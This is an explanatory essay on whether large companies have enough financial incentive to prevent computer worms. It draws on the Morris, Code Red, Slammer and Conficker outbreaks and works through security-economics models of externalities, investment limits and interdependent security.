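# Whether large companies have incentives to fix self-propagating software risks

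## What a worm is and what counts as underinvestment

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another without a person directing each step. It gets in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an attacker do what the owner did not allow. The company that made the software can usually remove the flaw with an update called a patch. But many of the people a worm harms are neither customers of that company nor owners of the machines that spread it, so the large companies that could stop an outbreak may not have enough financial incentive to do so.

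*A Failure to Learn from the Past* (Spafford, 2003) defines a worm as a program that runs on its own and sends working copies of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and does nothing until that program runs. Newspapers often use the two words interchangeably.

### How a worm spreads

An infected machine finds another machine, often by trying network addresses at random. It gets in by guessing a password or using an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), then installs a copy of the worm. Both machines then repeat the process, so the number of infected machines grows exponentially at first, doubling at regular intervals.

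Suppose that 10,000 machines share a vulnerability, one of them carries a worm, and each infected machine tries to infect one of the 10,000 at random every hour. Early on, almost every attempt reaches a clean machine, so the number of infected machines nearly doubles each hour and passes 970 after ten hours. After thirteen hours it is about 5,600, and more than half of all attempts hit machines that already have the worm. The fourteenth hour adds some 2,500 machines, the fifteenth about 1,600, and the sixteenth fewer than 400, because few clean machines are left. If *I* machines out of *N* carry the worm, the next hour adds roughly *I* × (1 − *I*/*N*), which produces an S-shaped, or logistic, curve.

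Real outbreaks have followed this curve fairly closely. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) tracked a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on July 19, 2001. Microsoft had released a patch more than three weeks earlier. When the worm became active again on August 1, it reached about 275,000 machines in the first day, probably fewer because owners had patched in the meantime.

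Eighteen months later, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, attacked Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (David Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put its doubling time at 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. The worm fitted into a single packet of data, and an infected machine could send copies without waiting for replies. At that rate, one infected machine would become more than 130,000 after seventeen doublings, in less than two and a half minutes. Slammer infected fewer machines than that, partly because its own traffic overloaded the networks, but it still reached over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

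Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within the hour, which relieved the networks but did not limit the number of infections, because those had already happened. When a worm spreads this fast, only money spent before the outbreak can prevent infections, and later spending just pays for cleanup. In Slammer's case, the patch had been available for about six months before the outbreak.

### The Morris worm

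The first worm to disrupt the internet widely appeared on November 2, 1988, when the network had about 60,000 computers. Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote it to spread by exploiting flaws in two common utility programs, guessing passwords, and using a feature that let users move between trusted machines without typing a password. The worm deleted nothing, but machines slowed down or crashed as copies piled up on them. This happened because one in seven copies never checked whether another was already running on the same machine.

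Nobody knows how many machines the worm reached. The usual figure is 6,000, which the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, traced to a guess about MIT. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), someone at MIT estimated that a tenth of the university's machines were infected, and others applied that share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, and estimated the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. The low end of that loss estimate must be too low, since two government laboratories alone reported losses totaling $172,500.

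Volunteers produced patches quickly, but vendors and some sites were slow to act. Spafford reports that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, sent out a partial patch within twelve hours and had patches for both programs by the next evening, though many sites received them only a day later. More than a month afterwards, several computer vendors had reportedly still not supplied their own. Vendors often held a fix back for the next version of their software, which could take six to nine months. One large vendor told GAO that each fix meant preparing about a dozen different patches and checking that none of them opened a new hole. Some sites didn't install available fixes, through neglect or because a researcher managed the machines part-time.

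No organisation was responsible for the internet as a whole. GAO recommended that the White House science office set up a group to coordinate internet security, but the office did not intend to, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. A federal court convicted Morris and sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,500, a small fraction of what those two laboratories alone had lost.

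### Who could interrupt the spread

Several parties can break the cycle, at different points. The software maker can write safer code and issue patches quickly. Much commercial software also contains free shared components written by outsiders. The maintainer of such a component, who is often unpaid, can repair it for every product that includes it. The owner of a machine, whether a hospital, a bank or a household, can install the patch, choose a decent password or disconnect the machine. For a router or a camera, the device maker has usually settled much of this in advance by choosing the default password and deciding whether the device can receive updates.

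Network operators can filter a worm's traffic or cut off infected customers. The economist Hal Varian proposed in 2000 that operators bear the cost of attacks launched from their networks, so that they would press their customers to install protection or provide it to them.

A government agency may know of a flaw before the software maker does. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a new way into Windows. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans. Keeping it secret would let the agency break into the computers of 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency gets credit for successful operations, but its superiors will probably never hear of the attacks on Americans that a patch would have prevented.

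In 2026, researchers experimented with worms that an AI model steers. The developer of such a model now also belongs on the list, because it decides what the model is trained to refuse and who may use it.

Often more than one of these parties could have stopped the same worm, which gives each of them a reason to wait for another to act.

### Who bears the loss

Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, generalized from observations of this kind, arguing that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when protection fails. *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), his survey with Tyler Moore of what was by then a busy field, starts from this claim and argues that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson credited a good part of the field's origin to his work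 with Varian. He called the story more complex than the account that is sometimes given, which dates the field from his 2001 talk.

Much of the early evidence came from cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was lying or mistaken. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and waves of fraud followed. Economists call this moral hazard: people take less care when someone else will bear the consequences. The banks that could push losses onto their customers ended up with more fraud, though the comparison is only suggestive, since the countries surely differed in other ways too.

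Worms also harm strangers. An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's decision that falls on others and isn't reflected in the price. Anderson and Moore compare an insecure machine on the internet to a car that pollutes the air or adds to a traffic jam, because the owner bears only a little of the harm. Varian's example was a home computer that attackers have taken over and use, along with many others, to flood a company's website. Anderson says a user might happily pay $100 for software that protects his own machine but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Slammer harmed strangers by accident when it led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. Probably few of the passengers had any say in how other people ran their databases.

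A firm's private loss is the part of the damage that it bears itself, including fines, lawsuits and lost business. The social loss is all of the damage, including the firm's share. In *Economics and Internet Security*, Moore and Anderson (2011) use the example of a power company that saves money by sending control messages over the internet. If an attack causes a long blackout, the company loses some revenue, while its customers lose heating, refrigeration and working days. Moore and Anderson expect the company to spend too little on protection because its private loss is so much smaller than the social loss.

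Protection can also be a public good, meaning that people can use it whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A flood wall is a typical example. The Berkeley patches of 1988 were another, since any site could install them and no site had paid for them. Public goods encourage free riding, which means benefiting from protection without contributing to it. Parents free ride if they skip a child's vaccination and count on other families to keep the disease away.

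### How much prevention is enough

None of this means that a firm should spend until the risk is gone. Tyler Moore, in *Introducing the Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010), points out that consumers could end online banking fraud tomorrow by giving up online banking, and that society would be worse off, because doing all that business offline would cost more than the fraud does. Some level of insecurity is therefore the right one. Underinvestment means spending less on prevention than the amount that would make prevention cost plus expected social loss as small as possible. (Expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.)

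In a hypothetical example, a worm that spread through a company's product would do $100 million of damage in total, and the company can choose among four levels of spending.

| Spending on prevention | Chance of an outbreak | Expected social loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | 4% | $4 million | $5 million |
| $3 million | 1% | $1 million | $4 million |
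| $10 million | 0% | $0 | $10 million |

The right amount is $3 million, which leaves a 1 percent chance of an outbreak. A maker that spends $1 million is underinvesting. One that spends $10 million eliminates the risk but wastes money, and the total cost to society is as high as if it had done nothing. An outbreak doesn't by itself prove underinvestment, because a maker that spends the right amount still has a 1 percent chance of one.

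The size of a security budget is also weak evidence of underinvestment. American banks spent less on security than European ones and had less fraud, because they spent the money better. Moore argues that when information is poor, money is probably going to the wrong defences, but society isn't necessarily spending too little on security overall.

In practice, the table's third column is hard to fill in with real figures. Victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and firms that sell security have reason to exaggerate. In 2009 the chief security officer of AT&T told the US Congress that cyber-criminals made more than $1 trillion a year in profit. That would have been about 7 percent of the American economy, and Moore thinks it was probably an extreme overestimate. Because the figures are so poor, claims of underinvestment usually rest on arguments about who bears the loss rather than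 on a measured gap between what a firm spent and what it should have spent.

The word "incentive" is also ambiguous, with three possible meanings. It may mean only that a firm gains something from a fix. Suppose the maker in the table would itself bear $10 million of the $100 million. Spending the first $1 million cuts the chance of an outbreak by six percentage points, which reduces the maker's own expected loss by $600,000.

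The company would not gain enough to justify paying for the fix, because it would spend $1 million to save $600,000. If its share of the damage were $20 million, the same fix would save it $1.2 million, so it would be worth the money. But the next $2 million of spending would save it only another $600,000, so it would stop there, $2 million short of the right amount. A company can therefore have an incentive to reduce the risk, act on it, and still underinvest.

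Employees make a company's decisions, and their incentives can differ from the company's. A manager might delay a fix that would pay for itself many times over if he is judged on meeting a launch date and will have changed jobs before any worm arrives. Anderson noticed a similar problem among corporate buyers, who often chose products they knew to be second-rate, or even defective, because the supplier was a big name and nobody was likely to be fired for choosing it.

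## How much a firm spends when others bear part of the loss

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) contains the best-known method for working out a security budget. Gordon and Loeb imagine a firm that has something to protect, such as a customer list or a website, and already has some defences. It is deciding how much more to spend. The firm counts only its own losses and is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million as equal to losing $10,000 for certain.

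Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. Let *L* be the firm's loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so that a $4 million loss with a one in ten chance of an attack gives an *L* of $400,000. Without further spending, the expected loss is *vL*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the firm gains

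[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*,

which is the reduction in its expected loss minus what it paid.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar buys a smaller reduction in risk than the one before. If the first dollar is worth spending at all, the gain is largest where the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

−(d*S*/d*z*) × *L* = 1.

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, apply the rule to an invented maker of household appliances. A breach of one of its databases would cost it $100 million and has a 20 percent chance of happening, so the expected loss is $20 million. The first $1 million spent on security halves that loss, saving $10 million. The second million saves $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth exactly the $1 million it costs, so the firm has no reason to spend more.

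The best amount to spend depends on the shape of *S*. Gordon and Loeb tried two families of formulas. The simpler one is *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys, and the other is *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1). In both families the best amount is less than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss *vL*, and often it is far less. In the simpler family with β equal to 1, it never exceeds 25 percent.

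Under the second family's formula, very vulnerable systems are so expensive to secure that a firm does best to leave them alone. With an *L* of $400,000 and α at 0.00001, it should spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. That may be sensible for the owner, but a worm can use an unsecured machine to infect other people's.

### When the 37 percent limit holds

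Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applied to every formula that met their assumptions. Lelarge (2012) proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that it holds whenever *S* is log-convex in spending, meaning that each additional dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it.

This is plausible if a firm buys many independent protections. For example, one might stop half of all attacks and another might stop a third of those that get through. If the firm buys the best-value protections first, each later dollar removes a smaller share of the remaining attacks. Strictly, the result also requires that the firm can buy fractions of a protection.

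To prove the bound, let *S*\* be the breach probability at the best level of spending *z*\*, and let *u* = *z*\*/(*S*\**L*), the ratio of spending to the remaining expected loss. Log-convexity and the one-dollar condition together imply that the original expected loss *vL* was at least *e*^*u* times the remaining one. Spending is therefore at most *u* × *e*^(−*u*) × *vL*. Since *u* × *e*^(−*u*) has a maximum of 1/*e*, reached when *u* is 1, spending is at most 1/*e* of the original expected loss.

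The 37 percent limit may not hold without log-convexity. In 2006 Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered threats that a firm can eliminate completely for a price *b*, with *S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* until spending reaches *b* and zero afterwards. As *k* falls towards 2, the best spending can approach 50 percent of the expected loss. A small change to the formula makes it satisfy Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions, so it refutes their guess that the 37 percent limit might be universal. Without their requirement that the second derivative of *S* be continuous, *k* can fall towards 1 and the best spending can approach 100 percent. When *k* is near 1, each dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left. Willemson also saw no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions described any real system.

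The spending limit can also fail when attackers adapt. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models attackers who also act in their own interest, and a defender may then do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss. A small change in how exposed the system is initially can then switch the best policy from spending heavily to spending nothing.

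Gordon and Loeb limited their model to a single period and excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends it to continuous time and to attacks that come in bursts, which is closer to how worms arrive. The 37 percent figure is best read as a rule of thumb for a firm that already has basic defences and is adding to them gradually, and it is a poor guide to the cost of fixing a particular vulnerability.

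### Adding other people's losses

So far, the firm considers only its own losses. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) uses the same model but replaces the firm's private loss with the social loss to find the best spending for society.

Their example uses the simpler formula with *v* = 0.64, α = 0.00001 and β = 1. The one-dollar condition then gives

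*z* = (√(α*vL*) − 1)/α.

If a breach would cost the firm $400,000, the firm spends $60,000 on security. If it would also cost outsiders $400,000, the total loss is $800,000 and the best spending level for society is $126,274. The firm spends $66,274 less than that, a shortfall of 52.48 percent.

Underspending by half raises the total cost to society by only about 8 percent. When the firm spends $60,000, the chance of a breach is 40 percent, and spending plus expected losses come to $380,000. At the social optimum they come to about $352,500, which is about $27,500 less. The difference is small because each of the last dollars spent to reach the optimum reduces expected losses by little more than a dollar.

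That changes if outsiders bear most of the damage, as they might with a worm. Suppose their loss is nine times the firm's. The firm still spends $60,000, but the amount that minimizes the total cost to society rises to about $406,000. Spending that much would reduce the total cost from $1.66 million to $912,000. But it is more than the firm could save for itself, because the firm's own expected loss before any spending is only $256,000.

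With a smooth formula like this one, a firm that spends anything on security underinvests at least slightly whenever a breach would also harm outsiders, because another dollar would always make a breach a little less likely, which would help them as well as the firm.

### Fixes that a firm makes or doesn't make

Many decisions about worms are all-or-nothing. A software maker either issues a patch or doesn't, and a router ships with either a shared default password or a unique one. Suppose a fix costs *c* and lowers the chance of an outbreak by *d*, and an outbreak would cost the firm *P* and everyone else *E*. The firm pays for the fix if *c* is less than *dP*, but the fix is worthwhile for society as a whole if *c* is less than *d*(*P* + *E*).

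Suppose an outbreak would cost a firm $40 million and others $160 million, and a fix would lower the chance of an outbreak by five percentage points. The fix is worth $2 million to the firm and $10 million to everyone, including the firm. If it costs $500,000, the firm will make it out of self-interest, even though four fifths of the benefit goes to others, and a subsidy would only change who pays. If it costs $5 million, the firm will refuse, and society will lose a net benefit of $5 million. If it costs $12 million, nobody should make it.

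So the only worthwhile fixes the firm skips are those costing between $2 million and $10 million. The strongest sceptical argument is that an externality can be very large and still make no difference to what a firm does. Showing underinvestment requires finding worthwhile fixes in that range, not just adding up the damage that worms do to bystanders.

### The sceptical case and the reply

Dourado (2012) generalizes this point in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Dourado disputes the common claim that security needs regulation because it benefits people who don't pay for it. Economists call an externality inframarginal when it arises only at levels of activity that nobody is considering. Dourado uses schooling as an example. Suppose society gains a great deal when everyone can read, children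 learn to read by the sixth grade, and nobody drops out before the ninth. Paying pupils to stay longer would then not increase literacy, even if it increased schooling.

Dourado thinks that much of the security of banks and other critical infrastructure is like this. A serious attack would cost these firms enormous sums, so they have reason to take the main precautions anyway, and the public benefits for free. The question is how much external benefit remains once a firm has taken every precaution that pays for itself. Dourado suspects that it isn't much, and that firms are held back less by weak incentives than by not knowing what else would work. Anyone who wants regulation should therefore name cost-effective precautions that firms neglect. (Regulated utilities are an exception, since Dourado accepts that their pricing rules may lead them to spend too little, but blames the government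 for that.)

People can also settle an externality among themselves. Economists used to cite bees and apple orchards as a market failure until the economist Steven Cheung found that growers routinely paid beekeepers for pollination. Dourado sees something similar among internet providers, whose security staff deal with infected customers at one another's request and expect the same in return. Sometimes the victim is the one who can prevent the harm most cheaply. When attackers flooded a Georgian newspaper's website with traffic during the 2008 war with Russia, the paper moved to Blogger, which runs on Google's much larger systems. These arrangements help less against a fast worm, because the owner of an infected machine can't bargain with thousands of strangers in ten minutes.

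Dourado argues that the evidence of market failure is weak, but he doesn't claim to have proved that the market works. He concedes in a footnote that an inframarginal externality can sometimes cause a failure when a choice is all or nothing, as it does with the $5 million fix. Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts, and the available evidence comes mostly from surveys.

In a 2009 survey that Dourado cites, Stewart Baker and two co-authors questioned 600 technology and security executives at infrastructure firms in seven sectors. They reported that security remained the top factor in technology spending decisions, even during a recession. Of the 12,840 executives PricewaterhouseCoopers interviewed, 71 percent called a greater focus on data protection an important priority. In a 2004 survey of financial firms, 63 percent had raised their security budgets over the previous year. Gordon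 and Loeb, however, thought an earlier American survey suggested that many firms were not investing enough. In that survey, 91 percent of respondents had detected a breach within twelve months, and those who estimated their losses put them at more than $2 million on average.

A firm that cared nothing for strangers could still rank security first and raise its budget every year because its own losses were growing, so these signs don't show that firms spend enough. Breaches don't show that firms spend too little either, since firms that spend the right amount still suffer them. The most direct evidence on Dourado's side is Kevin Soo Hoo's 2000 estimate that the last dollar firms spent on security earned them less than the last dollar they spent on other technology. That would mean firms overinvest from their own point of view. But the estimate measures the firm's own return, so it presumably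 leaves out what strangers gain, which is the part in dispute.

Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams, in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, argue for compulsory minimum standards, though not as a direct reply to Dourado. In their model, attackers keep joining in until the expected reward from one more attack no longer covers its cost. When one firm improves its defences, attacking firms becomes slightly less profitable, so some attackers give up and every other firm is slightly safer. The firm that paid has no reason to count this benefit. Further spending would still make other firms safer after it stopped being worthwhile for the firm itself, so the benefit is not inframarginal.

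In the paper's worked example, all targets are identical, and each bears the full cost of any attack on it. A single attack on an undefended target succeeds 10 percent of the time, a breach costs the target 10 units, and an attack costs the attacker 1 percent of the prize. Without regulation, each target spends about 4.4 units on defence and expects to lose more than 2 units to attacks. If a regulator makes every target spend about 4.6 units, nearly every attack becomes unprofitable. Each target's total cost, including the extra defence, falls by roughly 25 percent, from above 6.5 units to below 5.

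Pym and colleagues chose these numbers themselves, and the result depends on attackers who weigh up each attack. That fits extortion better than it fits a worm, which costs its author almost nothing for each additional victim. It doesn't fit Slammer at all, whose spread brought its author no obvious income. If the number of attacks stayed the same whatever the targets did, and firms didn't affect one another in other ways, each firm in the model would spend the right amount without any regulation. (Contagion, the subject of the next section, is one of those other ways.)

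Pym and colleagues' better evidence here is Conficker, a real worm first detected in 2008. At its peak in early 2009, it had infected between 9 and 15 million computers. It did little harm to the machines themselves but added them to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that attackers use to send spam or flood websites. Many of the machines belonged to call centres and other large offices. According to the researchers, cleaning up cost these firms more than living with the worm, so they were slow to do it. In 2011 Microsoft still counted 1.7 million infected machines.

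This comes close to what Dourado asked for, a known precaution that many firms neglected, though they could afford it, because the benefit went to others. Pym and colleagues don't say what the clean-up would have cost or how much it would have saved the botnet's victims, so some of it may have cost more than it was worth, even to society as a whole. Still, Conficker shows that the middle range exists in practice. Fixes probably fall into it most often when a worm does little harm to its host.

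### The most a firm can lose

Even if the law made a firm pay for all the harm it caused, the firm couldn't pay more than it owned. The legal scholars Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner, whom Dourado quotes, thought private contracts could allocate responsibility for harm efficiently only if, among other things, whoever directly caused the harm had enough assets to pay for it.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. The firm can lose at most its $10 billion, so its expected loss is at most $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $300 million a year would benefit society, but the firm would lose money on average by buying it, even if the law held it responsible for all the harm. If the safeguard cost $50 million a year, such a law would give the firm enough reason to buy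 it, since the firm would save more on average than it spent.

The limit distorts which safeguards a firm chooses as well as how much it spends. Suppose the firm could contain an outbreak early, reducing the harm from $100 billion to $20 billion. This would save society an average of $800 million a year but save the firm nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way. A firm in this position still has some reason to prevent outbreaks but almost none to make them smaller, unless it can reduce the damage to less than the firm is worth.

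A company worth $1 trillion could pay the whole $100 billion, so under the same law it would face the full $1 billion of expected loss. A small maker of cheap cameras might go bankrupt over a minor outbreak. Limited assets therefore matter least for the largest software companies, and if they underinvest, it is more likely because nobody makes them pay for the damage.

Gordon and Loeb expected that a firm facing an immense loss would become cautious and spend more than their formula recommends. That may be true of managers who fear for their jobs and founders who have all their wealth in the company. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so once a disaster wipes out that value, any further damage costs them nothing.

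## How contagion changes what protection is worth

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm's risk depends only on its own security spending. But a worm can also arrive from a supplier or customer whose network connects to the firm's, so the firm's risk also depends on their spending. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) analyze how this changes a firm's incentive to protect itself, using airlines as an example. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen.

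This happened in the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), a later paper with the same main title, traces the bomb to a bag checked in at Malta, on an airline with minimal security. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and again at London. Nobody inspected it at either airport, because the staff assumed someone had done so in Malta.

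### Two firms

Suppose two firms have connected networks, and each can buy protection at a cost *c*. An unprotected firm has a probability *p* of suffering an infection that starts on its own network, and a probability *q* of infecting the other firm. Protection prevents infections that start on a firm's own network but not those that come from the other firm. An infection costs *L*, and a second one does no further damage. Kunreuther and Heal's example sets *p* at 0.1, *q* at 0.2, *L* at $1,000 and *c* at $95. The table gives one firm's expected cost, and the other firm's is symmetric.

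| | The other firm protects itself | The other firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm protects itself** | *c* = $95 | *c* + *qL* = $295 |
| **The firm doesn't** | *pL* = $100 | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* = $280 |

If the other firm protects itself, spending $95 on protection saves $100, so it is worth doing. If the other firm doesn't, the same $95 reduces the expected loss from $280 to $200, which saves only $80. The saving is $20 smaller because the firm sometimes prevents its own infection but catches the other firm's anyway. In general, protection is worth *pL*(1 − *q*) when the other firm is unprotected.

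The example therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own choice. Either both firms protect themselves and pay $95 each, or neither does and each expects to lose $280. Both would prefer the first outcome, but if one firm expects the other not to protect itself, its best choice is to go unprotected too.

The problem the firms face depends on the cost of protection. Below $80, each firm protects itself whatever the other does. Between $80 and $100, each will pay if it trusts the other to pay, so they need only reassurance. Between $100 and $280, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both paid, but each would rather not pay even if the other did. Reassurance isn't enough in that range, so someone has to compel them to pay or change what they gain from paying.

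The size of the effect depends on what *q* means. Kunreuther and Heal introduce it as the chance that a dangerous bag accepted by one airline moves on to another, but in their table they use it as the total chance that an unprotected neighbour causes a loss. If *q* applied only after the neighbour had let something in, the chance of contagion would be 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent. Protection would then be worth $98 even beside an unprotected neighbour, and both firms would buy it. Contagion greatly weakens the incentive only when it is likely, as it was with Slammer.

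### Many machines on one network

A bomb in a suitcase destroys one plane, but one infected computer may infect every other computer on its network. Kunreuther and Heal therefore treat computers separately from planes. If *n* machines each have a different owner and nobody else is protected, one machine's chance of catching nothing from the others is (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1). Protecting that machine is worth *pL* times this chance.

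| Machines on the network | Value of protecting one if no others are protected | Expected loss per machine if none is protected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $80 | $280 |
| 10 | $13.40 | $879 |
| 50 | less than 1 cent | about $1,000 |

With ten machines, an owner who alone pays $95 for protection gets only $13.40 of benefit, although each owner would save $784 if all ten paid. As the network grows, the value of protecting a single machine approaches zero, so protection at any price above zero eventually stops being worthwhile unless others pay too. Airlines have less of this problem. In the same example, screening bags is worth at least $80 to an airline no matter how many airlines exchange them, because each dangerous bag can reach only one airline.

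"Everyone protects" is still an equilibrium on a network of any size, as long as *c* is below *pL*. If the other 49 owners have protected their machines, the fiftieth can't catch anything from them. Protection would remove its only remaining risk, so it spends $95 to save $100, as it would if it were alone. If protection costs more than $100, this is no longer an equilibrium. On the ten-machine network, no owner will buy protection at $500 per machine, even though every owner would be better off if all of them did.

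### Tipping

When both outcomes are possible, a few participants may be able to move everyone from the bad one to the good one, which Heal and Kunreuther call tipping. A critical coalition is a group whose decision to invest makes everyone else want to invest too, and a minimum critical coalition is the smallest such group.

Consider an example with three airlines, in which a bomb on a plane causes its airline a $1,000 loss. Airline 3 is careless and transfers a lot of baggage to the others, with a 30 percent chance of passing a bomb to each. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10 percent chance of loading a bomb onto their own planes and a 10 percent chance of passing one to each of the other airlines. Screening would cost them $85 each. While airline 3 doesn't screen, screening is worth only $63 to airline 1 or 2 if the other doesn't screen either, so neither does. If a regulator or a trade association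 makes airline 3 screen, the value to each rises to at least $90, and both start screening.

Airline 3 wouldn't start screening on its own, because screening costs it $200 and is worth $162. But airlines 1 and 2 each expect to lose $433 if nobody screens and pay $85 if everybody does, so they could pay airline 3 to start and still come out ahead. If screening cost airline 2 $95 instead, it would start only after airline 1 had followed airline 3. Heal and Kunreuther call this sequence cascading and compare it to a row of dominoes.

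The minimum critical coalition is the smallest group of participants whose decision to invest in protection would lead the rest to do the same. It can be found by ranking participants by how much expected harm each does to the others, then adding them from the top until the rest would follow. This group is also the cheapest to persuade, so a government or an industry body could concentrate on the participants who do the most harm and leave everyone else to act out of self-interest.

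The result depends on a second infection doing less damage than the first. If it did as much, preventing one's own infection would be worth *pL* whatever the neighbours did, and nobody's decision could change anyone else's. A second worm infection probably does some further damage, but less than the first, because the owner may have to clean up the machine again but a disk can be wiped only once.

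### When one firm owns many of the machines

Kunreuther and Heal give each machine a separate owner. Their formulas can also describe a large firm, although they don't do the following calculation. Suppose one firm owns eight of the ten machines and unrelated owners have the other two.

If nobody protects anything, each machine has an 87.9 percent chance of a loss. If the firm protects all eight of its machines, only the two outside machines can still infect them, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. The firm gains about $519 per machine for the $95 it spends on each. A separate owner of one of those machines would have gained $13.40. The firm gains more because its machines no longer infect one another. Protecting even one machine would be worth about $225 to the firm: $13 on that machine and $30 on each of the other seven.

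The two strangers also benefit without paying anything. Each one's expected loss falls from $879 to $280, a gain of $599. They end up better off than the firm, which pays $95 per machine for protection and still has an expected loss of $360 on each. If the firm counted the strangers' gains, protecting its eight machines would be worth $669 per machine instead of $519. Because it doesn't, it will refuse a measure that costs $600 per machine, even though the measure would be worthwhile for the ten machines together.

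A large firm may also have reason to pay for strangers' protection. Once the firm has protected its own eight machines, the two strangers are in the original two-party game, where protection costs $95 but is worth only $80 to whichever of them buys it first. If the firm paid one stranger just over $15, that stranger would buy protection, and the other would then buy it without being paid. This would remove the firm's remaining expected losses of $2,880.

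These figures make large firms look somewhat better than they should, because the model assumes that a protected machine infected by a neighbour doesn't pass the infection on. A real computer usually would, so a worm that got into one of the eight machines from outside could spread to the rest.

A large firm with 10,000 computers has a strong reason to keep a worm from spreading through its own offices. But that is a small fraction of the machines that Code Red infected, and most of the harm the firm's computers do to the rest of the internet falls on others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases a theorem about underinvestment in finance on the same externality. Size gives a software maker even less reason to prevent infections, because its customers own most of the machines that run its products.

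A firm can still have reason to adopt a protection before others do if it benefits from using it internally. Anderson and Moore observed in 2006 that more secure versions of some core internet protocols had trouble spreading because they were worth little until many others used them. SSH, which secures remote logins, and IPsec, which secures network traffic, had avoided this problem because a firm benefited from using them between its own computers. Similarly, companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices.

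### Whose effort counts

In a shared system, the outcome also depends on how individual efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three cases. Reliability can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort), on whoever does least (weakest link), or on whoever does most (best shot). Anderson and Moore illustrate these with a medieval city, whose defense depends on all the citizens in a war of attrition, on the laziest family guarding a stretch of the wall in a siege, and on the bravest knight in single combat.

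In Varian's model, participant *i* gains *v* if the system works and pays *c* for each unit of effort, so it chooses its effort *x* to maximise

*P*(*F*) × *v* − *cx*,

where *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts and *P* is the probability that the system works. Under total effort, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. Nobody else has a reason to add anything, because this participant has already gone past the point at which they would have stopped. Best shot gives the same result. Under weakest link, the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level, and the others match it, since anything more would be wasted.

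In an invented example, a large company would lose $10 million if a shared system failed, and a small one would lose $2 million. Each unit of effort costs either company $1 million, and the chance of failure is *e*^(−*F*).

| How efforts combine | Who contributes | Chance of failure | Chance of failure that is best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort or best shot | The large company alone | 10% | 8.3% |
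| Weakest link | Both, at the small company's level | 50% | 16.7% |

The large company's self-interest brings the system close to the ideal when one company's work is enough, but it achieves little when every company has to do its part, unless the large company pays for the small one's effort. The 50 percent is also the best case, since the two companies could settle at any lower level of effort, each waiting for the other to do more.

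When costs vary, adding participants makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone for whom the work is expensive. If all participants are identical, though, the best equilibrium in a weakest-link system produces the amount of effort that is best for society. A weak link therefore causes underinvestment only when some participants value reliability less or face higher costs than others, or when participants fail to coordinate.

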